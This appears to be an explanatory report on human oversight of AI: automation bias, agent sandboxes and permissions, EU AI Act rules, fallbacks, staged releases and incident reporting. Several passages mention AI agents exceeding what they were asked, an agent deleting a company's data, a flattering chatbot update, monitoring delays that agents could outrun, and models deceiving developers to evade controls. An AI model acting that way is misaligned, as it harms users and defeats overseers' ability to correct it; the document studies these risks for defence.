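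Explanations of an AI's output have been disappointing as a way to help people catch its errors. In a randomised study that Stein describes, systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI's output came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

An organisation can test a reviewer by planting known errors in the material she checks and counting how many she catches. Airport security does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer who used to catch 18 of 20 planted errors now catches 6, her employer learns of the decline before a real error gets through. The planted errors must be as plausible as real ones, or the score will overstate how well she catches real ones, and somebody must remove any she misses.

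Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias more when trainees experience deliberate failures than when instructors only warn them, though it does not remove the bias. A hospital could train staff the same way, using past cases in which its AI was wrong.

Sending people only the cases that software selects helps only if full review has already become superficial. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 decisions containing 100 errors and catches 30% of the errors, leaving 70. Software then selects 1,000 of the decisions for her to check, and these contain 80 of the errors. She now has ten times as long for each decision, and finds an error in one of every 12 or 13 instead of one in 100. If she catches 80% of the errors in the selected cases, 36 remain in total, including the 20 that the software missed and nobody reviews. A reviewer who could catch 90% of all errors by checking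 every decision would leave only ten.

The simplest way to limit which of an agent's actions need human approval is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can act freely because it cannot affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%. The protection depends on setting up the sandbox correctly. Agents can also do damage within the permitted area, and participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside it.

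Narrower permissions are another option. The software tested in *Options, Not Clicks* let people grant lasting permission for a limited purpose, such as sending email only to addresses at their own company. Its users granted these permissions 3.5 times as often as users of an ordinary design chose "Always Allow", and each one allowed much less.

Anthropic's automated check lets most actions proceed, blocks risky ones, and goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems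 themselves.

None of these studies shows that a remedy reduced injuries or losses in ordinary use. The evidence for having reviewers judge first comes from a low-stakes experiment, and the evidence for automated selection comes mostly from a company that sells it. An organisation can, however, plant errors to test whether any of the other remedies works for its own staff.

### What Article 14 requires

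Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

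- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation matters because two reviewers who each catch 30% of errors would together catch 51% if they worked independently, but might catch little more than 30% if the second deferred to the first.

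The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and tell the authorities.

None of this applies yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the main start date from August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amending law on EUR-Lex exempts systems on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

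Article 14 would not directly cover most of the cases described earlier, though hospital AI is the main exception. The Act excludes military systems, leaves cars mainly to vehicle law, and does not normally treat a coding agent or a general chatbot as high-risk.

### Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies do harm by reassuring the public about flawed systems and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. He proposed that agencies instead be required to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system.

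Htin makes a similar point about blame, calling the human overseer a "liability sponge". After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. The charge had some basis, because the driver had been streaming a television show, but Uber had given her a monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

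Defenders of Article 14 can reply that human oversight is only one of the Act's safeguards. The Act also requires risk management, accuracy and record keeping, and it describes oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after those measures. Article 26 requires the people overseeing a system to have competence, training, authority and support, not just to be present. It doesn't mention time or independent information, although "support" could include them.

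Another reply is that weak oversight is better than none. If an agency would use a system with a 1% error rate anyway, a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors reduces the rate to 0.7%. But if the agency's own staff had an error rate of 0.5%, and it replaced them only because the oversight requirement made the system seem safe, the rate would rise from 0.5% to 0.7% and the public would be worse off, as Green fears. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether such rules lead organisations to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, and there is little direct evidence on that.

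Regulators could meet much of the objection by requiring measurements of how well reviewers perform. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness gives little protection, and a company could satisfy a lenient inspector with a training slide. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check whether oversight meets the law. A demanding test would give reviewers plausible planted errors under normal working conditions and measure how many they caught and how many correct outputs they overturned. This would cost more than a checklist, and a regulator would have to decide what catch rate is good enough. But it would provide the evidence Green wants, as long as a system whose reviewers failed the test could not go into use.

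## Fallbacks: stopping safely, working by hand and undoing damage

When an AI system fails or is unsure, the fallback can be to stop, hand the work to a person, switch to a simpler system or reverse what the AI did. Fallbacks often work less well in practice than planned, because the staff, skills or copies of data they depend on may be missing when something goes wrong. They also have to start before the harm is done.

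| Fallback | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping in a safe state | The system halts where it should do least harm | The place or moment of the stop is itself dangerous |
| Handing over to a person | Someone takes control, answers a question or does the work by hand | Nobody is free, prepared or quick enough |
| Switching to a simpler system | A basic controller that engineers have verified takes over from the AI | The switch misses the danger or comes too late |
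| Reversing the action | Someone restores the data or cancels the payment | The effect is permanent, or nobody notices in time |

### Stopping: the minimal risk condition

Rules for automated driving call the safe stopped state a minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a vehicle can't continue its trip. The vehicle might have to stop because of a breakdown, a software failure, conditions the software can't handle, or a human driver who ignores a request to take over.

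The condition is less safe than its name suggests. In January 2020, BSI first defined it as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision, but since June 2020 the definition has required only a reduced risk.

No single way of stopping is safe in every situation. In one of BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway pulls onto the hard shoulder, slows gently and switches on its hazard lights. Its sensors still work well enough to get it there, and a car stopped in a fast lane is a danger to others, as the two Ford crashes showed. In another example, a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor stops immediately because it can no longer detect what is ahead. The right choice also depends on what has just happened. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was after hitting a pedestrian, while the Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout needed to get out of the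 way.

The international standard ISO (2024) distinguishes stopping in the traffic lane from stopping on the shoulder, and allows a vehicle to change from one to the other.

Limiting where and how fast a vehicle drives makes stopping safer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It caps the speed at 30 km/h (19 mph) and requires the car to immediately enter a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop, if it recognises damage or misuse. A car braking hard from that speed stops in about 5 metres, compared with about 70 metres from 113 km/h (70 mph).

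In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In April, SAE's *ADS* (2026), an engineering body's comment on the draft, had pointed out a gap. The draft required companies to report a vehicle that failed to reach a "mitigated risk condition", roughly a stop that reduces risk, but not one that reached this condition in an unsafe place. It also did not define an unsafe place. Under that wording, a car that stopped in front of a fire engine might count as having stopped successfully.

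### Handing over to a person

Some automated cars rely on a person inside to take over. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the technology company AUTOCRYPT, the UN rules require such a car to check that the person is ready before it hands over control and, if nobody responds, to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, meaning a stop.

Each remote helper serves many vehicles, so the handover works only if enough helpers are free. Suppose 1,000 driverless vehicles each ask for help once an hour and each request takes one minute. Those 1,000 minutes of work keep about 17 helpers busy, and the company puts 30 on duty. If the vehicles' problems are unrelated, more than 30 vehicles will need help at the same moment only about 0.1% of the time, so the team seems large enough.

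Then a power cut causes every vehicle to send requests for help ten times as often. The vehicles send 10,000 requests an hour, but the 30 helpers can answer only 1,800, so the backlog grows by 8,200 an hour. This is a common-cause failure, because one event causes the same problem for all the vehicles at once. The 0.1% figure depended on the assumption that vehicles run into trouble independently.

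If each vehicle stopped and waited for its answer before asking again, the backlog would level off when about 820 of the 1,000 vehicles were standing still. The other 180 would send 1,800 requests an hour, as many as the helpers could answer, and each stopped vehicle would wait about 27 minutes. The fleet would get most of the way to this state in a quarter of an hour.

Answering every request promptly would take at least 167 helpers, about 150 of whom would be idle in a normal hour. Reducing the number of requests would be cheaper. The company could send all its vehicles one instruction on how to treat a dark traffic light, so that each vehicle did not have to send its own request. It could also call in most of the fleet as soon as the power failed. Thirty helpers can support about 180 vehicles in these conditions, and the other 820 would do less harm in a depot than waiting for help in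 an intersection.

### Switching to a simpler system

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, an automatic system called Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce a family of designs that can limit an AI system the way Auto GCAS limited the pilot.

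The best-known of these designs is Simplex. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but comes with no guarantees, a basic controller that keeps the system safe, perhaps at the cost of performance, and a checker that chooses between them. They work together as follows:

1. The advanced controller, such as a neural network flying a drone, proposes an action.
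2. The checker calculates where that action would take the drone before the next check.
3. If the basic controller could still keep the drone safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the basic controller takes over and does something simple, such as hovering.
5. The advanced controller gets control back once the danger has passed or, in some designs, once a person has reset the system.

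In the third step, the system must be safe at that moment and still able to avoid danger afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can save. A car that can brake at a rate *a* and is a distance *d* from a wall can stop in time only if its speed is below √(2*ad*). With braking of 7 metres per second squared and 50 metres to go, the limit is about 26 metres per second (59 mph). If the checker and brakes take half a second to respond, the limit falls to about 23 metres per second (52 mph). A common way to allow for the time between checks, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to switch early, by a margin based on that time and on how fast the system's state can change.

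For this to work, the checker must be able to detect:

- how close the system is to danger, for example its speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle
- what the advanced controller is about to do
- whether the basic controller's assumptions still hold, such as a road dry enough for the expected braking
- whether the checker's own sensors are working

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, stress that a checker can detect a broken safety condition only if it receives the relevant information. If the AI's picture of a street leaves out a pedestrian, a checker that relies on the same picture will let the car drive on, even if the checker itself works correctly. The checker therefore needs some information that does not come from the AI.

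Running the advanced controller on the same computer as the checker and the basic controller creates a similar weakness. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only while the checker and the basic controller are running, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. The same fault could disrupt the advanced controller just as the protection is lost.

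Simplex's guarantee does not depend on how the AI works, which is a major advantage. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change the advanced controller, whereas a software update makes old test results much less useful. They still recommend having some confidence in the advanced controller.

Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the basic controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. In a case study of F-16s flying in groups, their method provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes gave unsafe commands.

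Simplex suits tasks in which engineers can define safety precisely, such as keeping an aircraft above the ground. Zheng and colleagues observe that even "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone specifies the conditions. Applying Simplex to a chatbot would be harder still. A fixed message with a hotline number could serve as the basic controller, but the checker would have to detect that a user was suicidal, and software already makes mistakes in detecting this.

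### Reversing the action

Undoing damage requires a copy or record that survives the failure and someone who knows how to use it. The backups PocketOS was counting on did not survive.

Organizations also have to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice the damage. Suppose a company keeps daily backups for 30 days, and an AI agent starts entering wrong addresses in its customer records. If nobody notices for 45 days, every remaining backup contains errors. If somebody notices after ten days, a clean backup still exists, but restoring it also erases ten days of correct changes. A log of individual changes would work better, because staff could reverse only what the agent did.

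In the invented payment example, a bank could hold every payment to a new recipient for 24 hours. The bookkeeper could then cancel the £9,000 payment, but only if something prompted her to look at it within that time. An automatic message could tell the real supplier that its money was on the way and show the last digits of the account number. The supplier, which has more reason to check than anyone else, would see that the digits were wrong and might warn her.

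No copy or delay can reverse a death or make people forget leaked information.

### The timing condition

A fallback works only if there is enough time to detect the problem, decide what to do and act before serious harm occurs. The F-16 instructor detected the dive and knew what to do, but he could act only through the pilot, who was unconscious. Auto GCAS could act in time because it could move the controls itself.

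AI agents make the condition harder to meet. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to analyse how a typical AI developer might supervise its own coding agents, and identified a 30-minute delay in monitoring as one weakness. An agent that takes an action every ten seconds would complete 180 actions in that time, and the one that deleted PocketOS's data needed only nine seconds.

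If the monitor can't detect problems faster, the agent has to act more slowly. The developer could delay only the irreversible actions, since limiting the agent to one action every half hour would make it useless. If two of the 180 actions were irreversible, the agent could carry on with other work while the monitor checked those two.

Deciding takes time too, especially if nobody knows who is allowed to decide. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents described a power to pause or restrict the agents but did not name anyone who held it. They caution that developers may have assigned this power internally without saying so publicly.

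California's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles include time limits. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. To meet this limit in a disaster, they will need enough staff for the busiest hour. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that officials can also order vehicles out of an emergency area, and that companies must ensure their fleets leave within two minutes. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the duty as sending the fleet an instruction to leave or avoid the area. That is easier to comply with, because a company can send the instruction on time even if a car is stuck and can't follow it.

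### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a documented fallback is not a control unless the organisation has also provided the resources for it. The paper is about British financial firms, which often name human oversight as their answer to AI failure. Shelby counts this as a control only if the firm has people to do the work, they can still do it without the AI, and they practise often enough. Skills may fade once people work with AI, so a firm needs to check that its staff can still work without it, even if the staff have not changed. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" if the firm has closed the manual process or let it decay.

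An organisation can lose a fallback without deciding to give it up. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm uses a chatbot to answer customers and keeps a call centre as a backup. While the chatbot works, the call centre looks overstaffed, and the firm is tempted to cut it. Each cut saves money and causes no visible problem until the chatbot fails and the remaining staff can't handle the calls.

A firm might start screening its payments with a machine-learning model instead of fixed rules. If it deletes the old rules, it has nothing to return to. Keeping them up to date would preserve a simpler system to use if the model fails. A second AI product might not help if it depends on the same underlying model as the first, because one fault at the supplier could then disable both.

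Staff also need to know when to start the fallback. An AI model that slowly gets worse still answers on time, so a monitor that only checks whether it is running will show nothing wrong. Shelby recommends regularly giving the model cases with known answers and deciding in advance how many mistakes should trigger the fallback.

Shelby argues from regulations and invented examples rather than measurements of real outages, so the argument does not show how many firms have fictional fallbacks or how much harm they cause.

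### How to rehearse a fallback

The most direct way to find out whether a fallback works is to use it. British financial regulators require firms to set a limit on how long each important service can be disrupted, and to show that they could stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. Other organisations can run the same kind of test.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort scans by urgency. Fifty scans arrive each hour, and the written plan assumes that staff can sort 30 an hour by hand. The doctors decide that more than 60 unsorted scans would be dangerous. On paper, the hospital can manage without the AI for three hours. It could test this as follows:

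1. Agree on conditions for ending the drill early, such as 40 unsorted scans, and keep the AI ready to switch back on.
2. Switch the AI off during a busy shift without telling staff the exact day.
3. Record how long they take to notice, who takes charge, how many scans they sort and how many they put in the wrong order.
4. In a separate exercise with old scans, leave the AI on but give some urgent cases a low priority, to see whether anyone notices and starts the fallback.
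5. Afterwards, check that the decisions staff made by hand have reached the patients' records.
6. Correct the problems and repeat the drill with other staff, including those who work at night.

If staff sorted only 20 scans an hour, the backlog would reach 60 in two hours instead of three. The hospital would have learned this at little risk, and could train more people or arrange to send scans elsewhere.

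The case that drills expose such gaps is stronger than the case that they reduce harm. Shelby recommends exercises but gives no measurements of their effect. The closest evidence is Stein's report that practising with deliberate failures reduces automation bias in aviation, though less bias may not lead to fewer accidents. Drills can also teach the wrong habits, as the Patriot crews' set drills may have done.

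### Idle staff, slower service and false alarms

On an ordinary day, an average of 13 of the 30 remote helpers in the staffing example are idle. A company can give them other work, provided they can drop it immediately. Keeping people in practice also takes time. If a case takes one minute with AI and six minutes by hand, doing one case in ten by hand raises the average to 1.5 minutes, 50% more than if AI were used for every case.

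An organisation can lose a fallback if false alarms lead people to switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to do so. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To decide when the system should act, they had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that pilots would not find a recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The designers accepted a smaller safety margin so that pilots would leave the system on.

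Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, which can reopen needlessly without much harm because people can usually take the stairs. A driverless car is somewhere in between. Suppose a fleet makes 20,000 trips a day, and its checker triggers a needless stop once in 10,000 trips and a necessary one once in a million. In 50 days, the cars will make 100 needless stops and one necessary one. On a hard shoulder, the 100 stops might only delay passengers, but in fast traffic they could injure more people than the one necessary stop protects.

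## Finding failures after release: staged rollout, incident reports and recalls

Some faults appear only once large numbers of people use a system. A developer can limit the damage by releasing a new version in stages and stopping if something goes wrong. After that, the developer depends largely on reports from users and other organisations. These can reveal a fault, but they seldom show how common it is, and many failures never reach anyone who could fix them. Ford learned of the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio from an online forum, and of the one in Philadelphia from federal investigators.

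### How a staged release works

In a staged release, a few users get the new version first, and the developer widens access only if agreed measures stay within limits. Suppose a company's chatbot handles a million conversations a day. It could release an update as follows:

1. Write down what to measure, which results will stop the release and who can stop it.
2. Give the update to staff for a few days to catch obvious faults.
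3. Give it to 1% of users, chosen at random, for a week. Everyone else keeps the old version, which provides a comparison.
4. If the results stay within the limits, repeat with 10% of users and then with everyone.
5. Keep the old version ready throughout, so that the company can restore it quickly.

Comparing the two groups works well for common faults. If the old version flatters users in 2% of conversations, a rise to 2.2% in the first group would be too large to explain by chance. For a severe fault, the company might stop the rollout after one confirmed case. A first stage like this would have exposed far fewer people to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but OpenAI would still have had to measure flattery to find the problem.

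Rare faults are harder to catch. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that a week without a failure leaves open:

| Users with the update | Conversations in a week | Highest failure rate left open | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 7% |
| 10% | 700,000 | 1 in 230,000 | 50% |
| Everyone | 7 million | 1 in 2.3 million | 99.9% |

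The first two stages together would miss a one-in-a-million failure nearly half the time, but after the full release it would happen about once a day.

These figures hold only if the company notices every failure. If it hears of only one in ten, 70,000 conversations give it no more evidence than 7,000 would, and after a week with no reported failures the true rate could still be 1 in 2,300. Some harm also takes longer than a week to appear, for example when someone stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice and falls ill a month later. Other failures appear only when the release is large enough. A trial with 20 driverless taxis could not overload a team of 30 remote helpers, however long it lasted.

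Regulators can stage a release too. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxis from parts of eight vehicle safety standards. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), NHTSA can widen the company's operating permissions as its technology matures. This will work as a staged release only if NHTSA decides in advance what results would lead it to widen or halt those permissions.

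### What US carmakers must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report crashes involving vehicles already on the road. The current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. They cover crashes on public roads in which the vehicle's automation was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Stricter rules apply to automated driving systems, including those in driverless taxis.

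| Result of the crash | Partial automation | Automated driving systems |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Other damage above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved |

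Before June 2025, manufacturers also had to report partial-automation crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, and had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA has stopped asking several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information, and no longer requires monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that annual paperwork has fallen from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

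Removing duplicate reports probably loses little information. No longer requiring crashes to be reported just because a vehicle was towed could lose more, because a partially automated car can now hit a barrier hard enough to need towing and nobody has to report it if no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. The fault behind such a crash might kill someone at a higher speed. NHTSA replies that it kept the kinds of report that had most informed its investigations, and that it also uses complaints and press coverage.

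NHTSA's crash-reporting order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it doesn't cover a driverless taxi illegally passing a school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA investigated Waymo's school-bus violations because of media reports rather than crash reports. Such a case may continue after a recall, and NHTSA is now checking whether Waymo's remedy worked.

A company that fails to report faces fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

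### Crashes that manufacturers do not hear about

Companies can report only the crashes they know about. Ford submitted 35 reports on partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them about fatal crashes. The NTSB lists how Ford learned of each:

| Source | Reports |
|---|---|
| The driver or a representative | 16 |
| A vehicle owner's complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
| Data sent by the vehicle | 2 |
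| An inquiry from the NTSB | 1 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 1 |
| Ford's own testing | 1 |
| Unknown | 11 |

Even the two reports listed under vehicle data do not show that a customer's car alerted Ford to a crash. One involved Ford's test of a system still in development. In the other, the driver told Ford about the crash, according to the report's description.

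Ford found the forum post about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when the NTSB asked for details. The Philadelphia car had automatically called 911 after the impact, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Ford had not designed its data collection to detect reportable crashes, and its cars did not notify the company even when an airbag deployed.

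Tesla submitted 2,439 reports over the same period, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers, and 83% of its reports came from vehicle data. Its drivers may have used partial automation much more than other manufacturers' drivers did, but better detection alone can produce a large gap. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 reportable crashes. If one learns of 90% of them and the other of 5%, they will report 900 and 50, an 18-fold difference due entirely to detection.

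The NTSB concluded that crashes with partial automation are probably underreported. It recommended that NHTSA require new cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer of any reportable crash. This requirement would not cover the millions of cars already on the road. Incomplete reporting can still reveal defects, because one well-described crash can be enough to start an investigation. NHTSA says the reports on partial automation have informed numerous investigations.

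### Recalls of AI medical devices

Problems with hospital AI also appear soon after release. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA to its recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and 79 of them (43%) came within a year of authorisation. That is about double the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route, called 510(k), which does not require a company to test a device on patients in a prospective study.

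The 43% is a share of recalls, and some devices had several, so it does not mean that nearly half of the devices failed in their first year. Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of devices went their first year without a recall and 91.8% went five years without one.

The most common cause, in 109 of the 182 recalls, was a diagnostic or measurement error. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of authorisation. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The difference may also arise because large companies have more customers to notice faults and more staff to handle recalls.

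In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one, but the link was much less certain once they accounted for other differences. Of the 31 devices reported to have been used in ways the manufacturer did not expect, 12 had been recalled. That fits the idea that how people use AI matters as much as the software, but it does not prove that misunderstandings caused the recalls, since some of the reports may have come after a recall drew attention to the device.

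*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices had been recalled, a lower rate than for other devices authorised through 510(k). Many AI devices are recent, so some of their faults may not have been found yet. Lee and colleagues also could not count faults that companies fixed through ordinary software updates without calling them recalls.

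One proposal is for medical device authorisations to expire unless the company provides further evidence. This would extend the idea behind staged release to these devices, but hospitals would need a plan for replacing a device whose authorisation lapsed.

### Why device reports cannot show cause

The FDA also collects over two million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions across all devices, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that these reports alone cannot establish how often a problem occurs or what caused it. The TruDi reports from sinus surgery had the same limitation.

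Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None included where the event happened, and 73% did not include whether the reporter was a health professional. Two reports were classified as deaths, both involving users of a blood glucose monitor. In both, the text indicated that the death was unrelated to the device.

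Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. Those devices might be unusually faulty or popular, or their makers might be conscientious about reporting.

The reporting form also suits AI less well than hardware, where someone can report a stopped pump as a malfunction. If software misses slightly more tumours in one group of patients than in another, each miss looks like an ordinary mistake, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many patients.

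### How to read incident counts

The number of reports depends on how often people use a system, how often it fails, and how likely someone is to notice and report a failure. We can't tell from the number alone which of these has changed. If reports double from 100 to 200 while use grows from one million to four million uses, the reported failure rate has halved, from 1 in 10,000 uses to 1 in 20,000.

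NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that manufacturers do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so no one can tell from the public data which system crashes least per mile. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to collect the mileage driven with automation on, and in 2026 it classified the agency's response as unacceptable. NHTSA argues that its order is an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation.

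Duplicate reports inflate incident counts, since two companies may report the same crash and NHTSA cannot always match the reports. In collections based on press coverage, such as the AI Incident Database, a famous case can prompt journalists to look for similar ones, so the count may rise even if failures do not. Missing reports make counts too low, and the number missing is usually unknown.

Counts are more informative when other conditions stay the same. If complaints about a product triple in the week after an update, and its use and complaint form have not changed, it is reasonable to suspect the update.

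### Article 73 and SB 53

Two newer laws require companies to report serious AI incidents more generally:

| | Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power |
| What they must report | Incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered models, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls |
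| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Start | With the high-risk rules, from December 2, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

The EU's high-risk rules have not started, so Article 73 should not produce reports until they do. In California, companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the office's first anonymised summary is due from January 1, 2027, so there is no official public count yet.

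The EU's definition can cover harm from over-reliance, where a person acts on a wrong output, because it includes the word "indirectly". But most incidents with medical AI will stay under the EU's separate rules for medical devices. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, so it would exclude most of the accidents described earlier. The deletion of PocketOS's data, for example, injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe.

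Both laws count the reporting deadline from when the company learns of an incident, as NHTSA's order does. A company that monitors its product poorly can therefore meet every deadline and still report incidents long after they happen. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a 15-day limit would have started only then.

The EU also lets providers establish that a link between the system and the harm is at least reasonably likely before reporting an incident, provided they meet the overall deadline. NHTSA wants companies to report mere allegations, while the evidence is fresh. This produces more reports that turn out to be wrong, but gives a company less room to decide that its own product was not to blame.

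### What aviation learns from near misses

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain ridge while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

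In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and close calls in confidence. NASA runs it and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

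Near misses reveal hazards sooner than accidents do because they are more common. Suppose a fault causes an accident once in ten million uses and a near miss once in 100,000. After 300,000 uses, there is a 95% chance that at least one near miss has happened, but only a 3% chance of an accident. Near-miss reports are voluntary, so they can't provide failure rates, but they can show how a mistake happened because everyone involved survived and can describe it.

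AI has no comparable system in wide use. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses with automated vehicles because reporting them would create extra work for companies. An AI developer may record that its monitor blocked a dangerous command, but a competitor whose system has the same weakness might never hear of it. Employees also lack the protection that pilots have, and companies may worry that a report will help attackers or become evidence in a lawsuit.

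Some near misses with AI would be hard to collect even with such protection. A pilot who barely clears a ridge knows it, but someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice and recovers anyway may never learn that the advice was wrong.
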